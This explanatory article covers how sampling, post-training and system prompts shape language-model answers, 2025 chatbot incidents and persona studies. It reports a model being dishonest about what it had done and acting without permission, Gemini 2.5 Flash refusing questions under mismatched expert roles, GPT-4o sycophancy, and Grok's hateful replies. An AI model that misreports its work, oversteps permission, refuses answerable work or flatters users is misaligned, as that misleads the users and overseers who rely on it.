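# How system prompts and fine-tuning change a language model's answers, and why models fall back on a typical answer

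## What shapes a language model's answer

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Developers fit its internal numbers, called weights, to a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that have had further training to follow a question with a helpful reply. A chatbot's answer depends on that further training and on any text the company running it puts before the question. It also depends on chance, so someone who asks the same question twice often gets two different answers.

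### Probabilities, draws and temperature

Language models work in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Alibaba's Qwen models have a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, and a token is three to four characters of English as a rule of thumb, according to *Key Concepts* in the Qwen documentation. Given a text, a model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. An answer is therefore one draw from a huge set of possible answers. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

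A setting called temperature, T, changes how the software draws the next token. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This can change the gaps between the probabilities but not their order. If the only three possible tokens have probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, those probabilities stay the same at T = 1. The leading token rises to 97% at T = 0.5 and falls to about 59% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%.

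Researchers often cut off the least likely tokens as well. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a "top-p" of 0.95. This top-p setting limits the choice of each token to the most probable ones that together hold 95% of the probability. They used the same settings for every model, although the recommended temperature for the untuned model is 1.0. Measurements of variety are hard to compare between studies that use different settings.

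### From base model to assistant

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. It produces a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next piece of text. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer, or with more questions if the text looks like an exam paper. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion tokens of text that favours code, mathematics and general knowledge. The developers deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in that second batch, so a base model may already have been trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text.

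Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still learns to predict the next token, but on example conversations with good replies, which makes similar replies more probable. The examples can come from other language models instead of people. Karouzos and colleagues count about 2.3 million examples for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering, all from two other models.

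Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself generates and makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Developers call such scores verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines preference training and reinforcement learning by taking the score from a reward model, a second model that developers have trained on people's comparisons of answers.

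Developers order the stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists them for several open models. OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO and a final alignment stage after DPO. One line of Olmo 3 skips SFT and DPO. "Post-trained" is therefore a loose description, and it helps to have checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from particular points in its training. Ai2 has released an Olmo 3 checkpoint from the end of each stage, so anyone can put the same question to all of them and see where the answer changed. Outsiders can also train a released model further on data they choose, which produces a model called a fine-tune.

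### The conversation as the model receives it

Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The dialogue on the screen reaches the model as one string, and a chat template adds fixed markers to show who each part comes from. The system prompt, usually at the beginning, contains instructions from whoever deploys the model.

In an example from Qwen's documentation, the system prompt is "You are a cat." and the user types "hello". The software combines them into one string, with the system prompt first. Each message has a marker at its start and another at its end, and the word "system" or "user" follows the start marker. The string ends with another start marker and the word "assistant". The model continues from that point, and its reply in the example begins with a meow. When the user writes again, the software appends the reply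 and the new message and runs the model on the whole string.

That unfinished last turn is necessary because, according to Hugging Face, a model may otherwise continue the user's message instead of replying. The markers are conventions that a model learns in post-training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are fine-tuned from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the other's.

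A model may receive a system prompt even when the user leaves it blank, because the chat template can insert a default. Qwen 2.5's template inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Qwen 3's template has no default, but Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) notes that the model can still name its maker, which it must have learned in training. An experimenter comparing a system prompt with none has to check the final string the template produces.

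### Three senses of "reverting to the mean"

When the prompt specifies no role, view or style, a model gives its default answer. People often call such answers average and say that models revert to the mean. These descriptions may refer to any of three things.

One way a model falls back on a typical answer is by repeatedly giving its most probable one. This answer is the mode, which can be far from the mean. *Mysteries of mode collapse* describes asking text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, for a random integer between 0 and 100. The model most often gave 97, whereas a uniform random choice would have a mean of 50. When asked whether bugs are real, it repeatedly replied that there is no one answer, with many of the tokens at over 99% probability. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and 1.9 produced incoherent text, because the sensible alternatives had so little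 probability that nonsense was sampled along with them. Some concentration is desirable in an assistant. If a claim is 80% likely to be true, answering "probably" every time is better than answering "yes" four times out of five and "no" the other time. Concentration becomes a problem when a request has many good answers, such as a request for a poem.

In survey research, the phrase refers to numbers that bunch too closely around an average. Researchers give a model a persona, or description of a respondent, and have it answer a questionnaire as that person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared such answers with real ones in four datasets. In three of them, the standard deviation of the model's answers to a typical question was 0.63, 0.58 and 0.49 times the human figure. In the fourth, on the 2016 US election, it was 0.99 times, so bunching is common but not universal.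 A realistic spread also doesn't guarantee that individual answers are right. One fine-tune of GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread from 63% to 93% of the human figure, but made the model worse at predicting how people differed in their answers to particular questions.

When a language model answers as a persona, its answers can bunch around the average for people with that profile. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey and put 15 attitude questions to two models. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated at 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile. The real respondents' own answers correlated with that average at only 0.44, so the model kept closer to the typical answer than real people did. Gemini's answers correlated at only 0.28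 with those of the actual people behind the personas. GPT-5-mini's results were similar.

Sampling more answers from a model does not restore the missing differences between people. When Suchecki and Florès ran the same personas repeatedly, the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the profile leaves unexplained. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), adjusting the temperature moved average scores by at most about 0.02 points on a four-point scale and changed their spread only modestly.

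Models' answers may well bunch together because models tend to give the most probable answer. *Beyond Averages* (2026) suggests this explanation, which it calls "mode-seeking generation", for a survey about brands and promotions in which most models failed to vary their answers to one type of question as people did. But answers can also bunch around the mean, which may not be a common answer. If half of a group answers 1 and the other half 5, the mean is 3, which nobody chose. A model that always gives 3 has a different fault from one that always gives 5, which is one of the two most common answers.

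The remaining sense concerns character. Post-training gives a model a default role, the helpful assistant, and the model may return to it after being told to play someone else. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models while they played 275 roles, and again while they played none. The assistant lay almost at one end of the main direction in which the roles differed, near evaluators and consultants, with bards and ghosts towards the other end. "Mean" is therefore a poor word for the default character, which is the usual one but far from the middle of the characters a model can play. The pull towards it is also weaker than the phrase implies, since Lu and colleagues found that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own workings, often drew models away from it.

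### Measuring variety

To measure how much answers vary in meaning, researchers use a second model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The mean pairwise cosine distance is the average over all pairs of answers, and it is 0 when all the embeddings point the same way.

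The other measure is the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally common kinds of answer that would have the same Shannon entropy as the actual answers. Once the answers are sorted into kinds, the entropy is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each kind, and the effective number is the exponential of H.

Suppose that ten requests for a metaphor about time return "river" eight times and two other metaphors once each. With shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, "river" contributes 0.18 to the entropy and each of the others contributes 0.23, for a total of 0.64. The effective number of metaphors is the exponential of 0.64, or about 1.9. If all three metaphors were equally common, it would be 3. Mean embedding distance is calculated over pairs of answers instead. The ten answers form 45 pairs, and 28 of those pair "river" with "river". If those 28 pairs are at distance 0 and every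 other pair is at 0.6, the mean is 0.23. Replacing one of the rarer metaphors with a more outlandish one would raise the mean distance but leave the effective number at 1.9.

Entropy depends on how the answers are sorted into categories, which takes judgement, such as deciding whether "stream" counts as a river. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) labels the content of generated stories and measures the entropy of the labels, which was lower for instruction-tuned models than for base models. Karouzos and colleagues avoid sorting by using the Vendi Score, which calculates the effective number of distinct answers from the similarities between their embeddings. For 16 answers, the score ranges from 1, when all are identical, to 16, when none resembles another.

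Entropy over single tokens is a different quantity and can mislead. *Mysteries of mode collapse* relays an anecdote about a model that OpenAI had trained too hard to produce positive text, so that all its stories ended at a wedding party. A commenter on the follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, pointed out that such a model might still have high entropy at each token, and proposed measuring embedding distance instead. The post's author had tried this and found large distances between similar texts, so embedding distances need checking too.

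### The term "mode collapse"

The term comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second cannot tell from real ones. The first network sometimes ends up producing only a few kinds of image. The pseudonymous researcher Janus applied the term to language models in the 2022 forum post about bugs and random numbers. Conjecture, the company where Janus did the work, hosts a copy dated 8 November, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which records that the original title ended in "due to RLHF". On 19 November Janus corrected this mistake, explaining that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports that OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and highly scored model outputs, and that RLHF came only with text-davinci-003.

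The follow-up post, from March 2023, reported that text-davinci-003 did not collapse to 97 on the random-number prompt. This does little to rule out RLHF as a cause, because the test covered only a handful of prompts and one commenter found the newer model's poems much more alike than the older one's. The term "mode collapse" remained in use after the dispute, and *Generative AI mode collapse* uses it for the loss of creativity or diversity after either RLHF or instruction-tuning. "Loss of diversity" means that a model's answers to the same prompt differ less than before, and it describes the same observation without specifying a cause.

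## Two changes to deployed chatbots in 2025, one to instructions and one to training

In 2025, two companies each published an explanation for a sudden change in their chatbot's answers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed a few lines added to the instructions of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. OpenAI blamed the post-training behind an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time.

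### Grok's instructions

X users can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. On 4 July 2025 Musk wrote that the bot had improved significantly. By 8 July it was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in a video game, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. It also praised Hitler. CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted* quotes a reply that accused a woman of celebrating the deaths of white children in Texas floods and offered her surname, Steinberg, as the explanation.

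xAI disabled the bot that afternoon and explained the fault on 11 July, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to software upstream of the bot had begun adding an old set of instructions to its prompt. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model and affected no other service running on one of its models.

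The old set contained eleven instructions. xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes, and blamed three of the instructions. One was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them in the response. The third was to reply "just like a human", be engaging and not repeat what the post had already said. xAI did not blame a line calling Grok "maximally based", slang for unapologetic about one's opinions, or a line against deferring blindly to mainstream authority or media.

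The harm from the three lines depended on the posts Grok was answering, because a thread on X becomes part of the model's input along with the instructions. According to xAI, the line about tone led Grok to prioritize consistency with earlier posts, including hateful ones, over answering responsibly or refusing. In a friendly thread about baseball, the same lines would presumably have produced friendly replies. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

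xAI deleted the added instructions, removed the old code and reworked the surrounding system. It also published the bot's new system prompt, something it had promised to do after an earlier incident. On 14 May someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, according to a company statement quoted by IT-Online. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about HBO's changes of name or a baseball player's salary, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recounts. xAI responded by publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. But the software developer Simon Willison found that the July line about offending people did not appear anywhere in the published history. Anyone who checked the public prompts that week was reading something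 other than what the model received.

### GPT-4o's training

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025, and users soon complained of flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a dangerous example in which a user posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

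OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the training changed. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

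A made-up example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has 20%, the frank reply has the higher total, 0.80 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply has the higher total, 0.75 to 0.65, and training makes flattering replies more likely.

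Besides introducing user feedback, the update changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the feature that carries information over from a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" when combined with the others.

The update then passed most of OpenAI's checks. It generally did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions before release, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare the results with the old one's, people seemed to like the update. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn approval was likely to do well in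 them, whether by being helpful or by flattering users.

Experienced staff at OpenAI talk to each new model at length, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

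OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. It says the edit quickly reduced much of the harm, but it gave no figures for how much flattery the edit removed. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference". A change to the default affects everyone who has not asked for something else, and few users think to ask a chatbot not to flatter them.

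### Why neither incident is a controlled experiment

In the Grok incident, a few lines of text appear to have greatly changed the answers of a fixed model. In the GPT-4o incident, a change in training appears to have altered the model's answers to ordinary questions. Both readings are plausible, but each depends on the company's account of what else stayed the same.

Over the weekend before Grok's posts, xAI had also changed the published prompt (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). It added instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media "are biased", a line quoted in Fortune (2025). Willison at first guessed that these instructions caused the posts, but xAI later blamed the unpublished lines.

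Some observers doubted that any such line could cause this behaviour by itself. *No Grok No*, a forum post written on 9 July, before xAI's explanation, argues that the published change would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Its author suspected fine-tuning, perhaps along with changes to how Grok used posts and search results. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that even if a prompt did unlock the behaviour, this would reflect badly on how xAI had made the model safe.

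Bicking's point is compatible with xAI's account. The added lines could be the change that happened on 7 July, while the model's training determined how much damage they could do. *No Grok No* relays reports that the private version of Grok behaved normally throughout, which is some evidence against the fine-tuning theory. If both versions ran on the same model, the cause was something specific to the public bot, such as its instructions or the threads it was reading.

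Neither company published the rate at which its chatbot misbehaved. The replies that spread on X were the ones people found most shocking, and some users were trying to provoke them. *No Grok No* says that its examples are hand-picked and somewhat engineered, and warns that posts can carry invisible instructions that screenshots don't show. To measure the effect of the added lines, one would need the share of antisemitic replies to similar threads before 7 July as a baseline. Measuring the effect of the April update on flattery would also require an earlier baseline, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before it.

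Each company also made more than one repair. While xAI was removing the added instructions, it said it was also acting to block hate speech before Grok posted it, so any later drop in hate speech could have had either cause. OpenAI had edited its system prompt before it restored the old model.

A successful prompt edit is also weak evidence of where a fault came from. Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked what it thought, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions. Willison records that xAI dealt with both problems by adding lines to the prompt, although xAI said the second arose because the model reasoned that it should align itself with the company. Companies edit prompts first because it is quick and requires no retraining.

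For a controlled test of the Grok lines, researchers would give one model the same threads many times, with and without each line, much as they do when they test assigned roles. xAI may have done this in its ablations, but it published only its conclusions. For an equivalent test of GPT-4o, researchers would train two copies that differed only in the thumbs-up signal and give both the same prompts.

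The New York Times came closer to a controlled test of Grok's politics. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters used Grok's programming interface to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok avoided answering under the 16 May prompt and named the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. It still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A business version without xAI's editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers.

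This is good evidence that short instructions shifted Grok's political answers, more on some topics than others. It doesn't establish what caused Grok to praise Hitler, which was a far more extreme effect than a shift on survey questions.

### Promised tests and further cases in 2026

xAI says that it was already testing the bot's system prompt before releases, using simulated versions of the kinds of people found on X. The July lines came in through other software, so the prompt that had passed those tests was apparently not the one in use. After the incident xAI reran the bot on simulations of the threads that had set it off, and added monitoring and further checks before release.

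OpenAI promised to measure sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and said it would announce even subtle changes. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of a model because of its behaviour. In *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, Pearl (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

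xAI does not appear to have published a comparable account of a prompt or training fault in 2026, though Grok has had further trouble. In August, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reported that Grok had blamed offensive posts on prompt injection, in which a model treats text planted in its input as instructions. A chatbot's explanation of its own faults is weak evidence, because it usually has no access to the records that would show what happened. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) commits the company to assessing risks on different versions of a model, before and after release. Testing new versions would not by itself have caught the fault of July 2025 if, as xAI says, the model was not the cause.

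Another case is better documented than either incident of 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Many of the mentions were in answers to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which used a system prompt calling for playful language. Responses with that setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

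The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for answering in the Nerdy style. When it compared answers to the same task, this reward gave higher scores to those with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. OpenAI also found that creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. Training under one system prompt had therefore changed the model's answers under others. OpenAI thinks that reusing models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, as developers do, then reinforced the habit. It found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5.

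OpenAI published rates and measured the change both with and without the prompt, which neither company had done in 2025. It did not report a training run without the reward, which would have been the most direct test of its explanation. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added a line against mentioning goblins to the instructions for Codex, its coding tool.

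## "You are a helpful assistant" compared with other roles and with none

The system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" gives a model a role, which researchers also call a persona. AI companies advise developers to assign more specific roles. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) quotes examples from company guides, such as "You are an expert AI tax analyst" from Anthropic and "You are a world-class Python developer" from OpenAI. The reasoning is that expert language tends to appear alongside correct answers in the text a model learned from, so a model should be right more often when it writes as an expert. Researchers can test this by asking a model the same questions with different roles and with no role.

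### Factual questions

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles, from lawyer and nurse to mother and best friend. One of them was "helpful assistant", which ChatGPT's default system prompt used at the time. Nine open models from the Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions in 26 subjects from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. Each role had four wordings, two that told the model who it was ("You are a lawyer") and two that told it whom it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer"). That makes about 1.6 million prompts for each model.

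The researchers estimated how much each role raised or lowered accuracy compared with asking the question alone. No role significantly improved accuracy. Most had no detectable effect, and a few lowered it, as "ecologist" did with Mistral. For two of the Qwen2.5 models, none of the 162 roles had a detectable effect. Telling a model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than telling it who it was. Accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher with a role from the question's own field than with one from another field, a difference of about ten questions out of 2,410.

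Different roles got different questions right, so accuracy would rise substantially if someone could pick the best role for every question. Picking it after the answers are marked shows little, because 162 random guesses at a four-option question would almost always include a right one. Zheng and colleagues tried several ways to pick the role in advance, including a classifier they trained to predict which roles would succeed on a question. Most did only marginally better than picking a role at random, and with Qwen they did worse.

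The first version of the paper, from November 2023, claimed that "adding interpersonal roles in prompts consistently improves the models' performance", as quoted by Learn Prompting, a site that teaches prompt writing. The Decoder's *Gender neutral and male roles can improve LLM performance* lists mentor, partner, chatbot and AI language model among the best roles, with police doing best for Flan-T5. "Helpful assistant" was not near the top. For the October 2024 revision, Zheng and colleagues replaced two of the three original models, LLaMA 2 and OPT, with newer families, changed the set of questions slightly, and no longer found a general gain. The newer models can't fully explain the change, because Flan-T5 was in both versions and most roles made no significant difference to it in the second.

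Some of the early gains were probably noise. The writer at Learn Prompting doubted that the differences between roles were statistically significant. Testing 162 roles at the usual 5% threshold should produce about eight apparent effects even if no role does anything. The results on gender show how unstable small differences can be. In the first version, roles such as "mother" did a little worse than roles such as "father", though David Jurgens, one of the researchers, told The Markup (2024) that the gap could be due to chance. In the final version, the masculine roles did slightly worse. Gender-neutral roles did best both times, but in the final version that group contained only "partner" and "parent".

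Basil and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, used newer models and harder questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with a PhD in the field score 65%. They added 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four. Six models from OpenAI and Google answered each question 25 times under each prompt, to reduce the effect of chance. The twelve prompt conditions were a baseline with no added role, a world-class expert in each of eight fields, a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

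On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably raised any model's accuracy. Roles portraying someone with little knowledge sometimes lowered it. All three of these roles lowered accuracy with OpenAI's o4-mini, and the four-year-old role lowered it with GPT-4o. It seems that a role can keep a model from using its knowledge but can't add to that knowledge.

The only significant gain on this test came from the young child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (p = 0.005). This may well be due to chance. With eleven roles and six models, there were 66 comparisons. If no role had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 28% chance of at least one p-value this low.

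On MMLU-Pro, no expert role significantly improved accuracy in five of the six models, and there were nine significant losses. In the sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, five expert roles raised accuracy, the engineer role by 8.9 points. Five gains in the same model are harder to dismiss as chance than one would be. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such benefit, so a developer could not have relied on the gains after changing models.

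Gemini 2.5 Flash also followed some roles too literally. When assigned the role of an expert in the wrong field, it refused an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts at each question, usually citing a lack of relevant expertise. If a test scores refusals as wrong answers, such a role lowers the model's accuracy without changing its knowledge.

Other studies have found more benefit from expert roles. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that they often helped or at least did no harm, while irrelevant details such as a name or a colour frequently lowered accuracy, even in the largest models. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) reports that expertise helped only on some narrow topics. It ranked 162 personas, a different set from the 162 used by Zheng and colleagues, by their average performance on MMLU across seven models. Over the whole test, using no persona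 ranked first. On psychology questions, the psychologist ranked first and no persona third. On health questions, no persona ranked first, and the doctors, dentists, nurses and other health workers had an average rank of about 59.

### What "no role" contains

All these comparisons need a control condition without a role, which can be hard to create. Zheng and colleagues' control had no system message, only a user message with the question and a request to reply with the option number. But when there is no system message, Qwen2.5's standard chat template adds a default one that includes "You are a helpful assistant." If the researchers used that template, the Qwen2.5 models were given a role in the control condition too. For those models, the experiment would then show that 162 roles did no better than a helpful assistant, and one of the 162 was almost identical to the control.

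Basil and colleagues also had a role in their baseline. They used the default system prompt for GPQA, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." They therefore found that a model given the role of a world-class physicist does no better than one given the role of a very intelligent assistant, and they did not test either role against an empty prompt.

Removing the system prompt can also leave a model's replies in a form that scoring software cannot read as answers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) describes a test of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, on a dataset of online comments. Nearly all of its replies were unreadable to the software when it had no system prompt or worked examples, but almost all were readable when it had a system prompt. Comparing accuracy between these two conditions would mostly measure formatting. Zheng and colleagues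 avoided this problem by putting the formatting request in the user message.

A system prompt may also explain the task, as it does in *One Battle After Another* (2025), which tests how well models follow instructions over several turns of conversation. In a trial on 50 samples, removing the prompt hurt Gemini 3 Pro more than any other model, while Llama 4 improved by about 2%. Gemini's loss isn't evidence that a role helps, because removing the prompt took away the explanation of the task.

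Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, compared the makers' default system prompts with alternatives. Their main study covers 46 models according to the abstract, or 36 according to an appendix. It tests instructions that software can check, such as "at least 400 words" or "no commas". It uses ten versions of each of 541 requests, including rephrasings, versions with an extra instruction and versions with a changed requirement, such as "around 450 words". A model gets credit for a request only if it succeeds on all ten versions. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original requests but succeeded on all ten versions for only 78.4% of them.

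A side experiment compared six settings: the default, three personas, a Python programmer and a prompt that urged the model to follow instructions well. The default tended to do best, and urging the model to follow instructions brought no improvement. Some personas lowered the score by up to 8.2%. One of them significantly lowered Qwen3-8B's score but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B's. The scoring is all-or-nothing across ten versions, which makes small effects look larger. If failures on the versions were independent, a drop of about 1% in the success rate on each would be enough to lower the score by 8.2%.

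For Qwen3-8B, "default" meant no system prompt at all, which Dong and colleagues say its provider recommends, so this result doesn't support the "helpful assistant" line. A plausible explanation is that models do best in the conditions their developers trained and tuned them for, which differ from model to model.

### Attitude questions

Roles have clearer effects on questions that have no correct answer. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 17 statements from a long-running German government survey about the environment. Seven statements concern feelings, such as anger when Germany misses its climate targets, and ten concern beliefs, such as whether growth has natural limits. Each set gives a score from 0 to 10, and higher scores are greener. Without an assigned role, 19 models scored above the 2024 German average on both scales, and only four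 scored below it on both. Most models differed only moderately from the public, with 22 falling within one standard deviation of the survey results.

This baseline also had a prompt, but it didn't assign a role. The prompt told the model to judge by the best information available and to answer with a single number. It added that the user lived in a two-person household in a large German city, in case that was relevant.

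The researchers then assigned roles to three of the models. Six were professional roles, including the chief financial officer (CFO) of a large corporation, an economically liberal politician and an employee of a group campaigning for environmental justice. To measure the effect of a role, they treated the two scores as coordinates on a map and calculated the straight-line distance from the baseline:

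d = √((F₁ − F₀)² + (B₁ − B₀)²)

F is the score for feelings and B the score for beliefs, with the role (1) and without it (0). A shift of 1.4 points on both scales gives a distance of about 2. The researchers also tried a second form of prompt, in which the user claimed the role ("I am the CFO...") and the model received no role of its own. These are the average distances over the six roles:

| Model | "You are..." | "I am..." |
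|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

Claude's answers changed more when the user claimed the role than when Claude had to play it. Kunkel and colleagues treat the change after a user's claim as sycophancy, since the user has only mentioned a job and has not asked for answers to suit it.

The roles mostly shifted the answers in the direction one would expect. The campaigner's role made all three models' answers greener on both scales, and the liberal politician's role tended to make them less green. Answers given in the CFO's role stayed closer to the baseline. The models were less good at matching a particular group's views. When the prompt described one of five groups that the survey had identified, from committed environmentalists to two kinds of opponent, the models' answers were still about 2 points away from that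 group's real position.

Distances also need a null comparison, because they can't be negative and even a harmless change of wording would usually give an average above zero. Kunkel and colleagues ran a "helpful assistant" condition as a second, neutral baseline. Its distance from the condition with no role would show how much of the movement comes from adding any role line at all, but their table of distances doesn't include it. Random variation is unlikely to explain shifts of this size, since they used a temperature of 0 and found that answers varied by only about 5% at 0.1, but this doesn't show how much a change of wording would move the answers.

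### From questionnaires to ordinary replies

People rarely ask a chatbot to rate its agreement with a statement without explaining its answer. A role might change such ratings without changing the model's advice. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, examined this problem in eight open models, using standard questionnaires for ten values, such as power and hedonism, and five personality traits, such as conscientiousness.

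Song and colleagues took 104 queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. Ratings from 681 people in earlier research had shown which replies appealed to people with each of these values and traits. Song and colleagues then calculated the log probability that each model assigned to each reply by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities. A model's score for a value is the average log probability of the replies associated with that value, with every query counting equally. A model that gives relatively high probability to replies favoured by power-seeking people gets a high score for power.

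Questionnaires gave quite a different ranking of a model's values than its replies did. Song and colleagues compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The rankings from two values questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other, but only 0.31 and 0.28 with the ranking from the replies. For personality traits, the correlation was 0.77 between the questionnaires, and 0.26 and 0.11 between the questionnaires and the replies.

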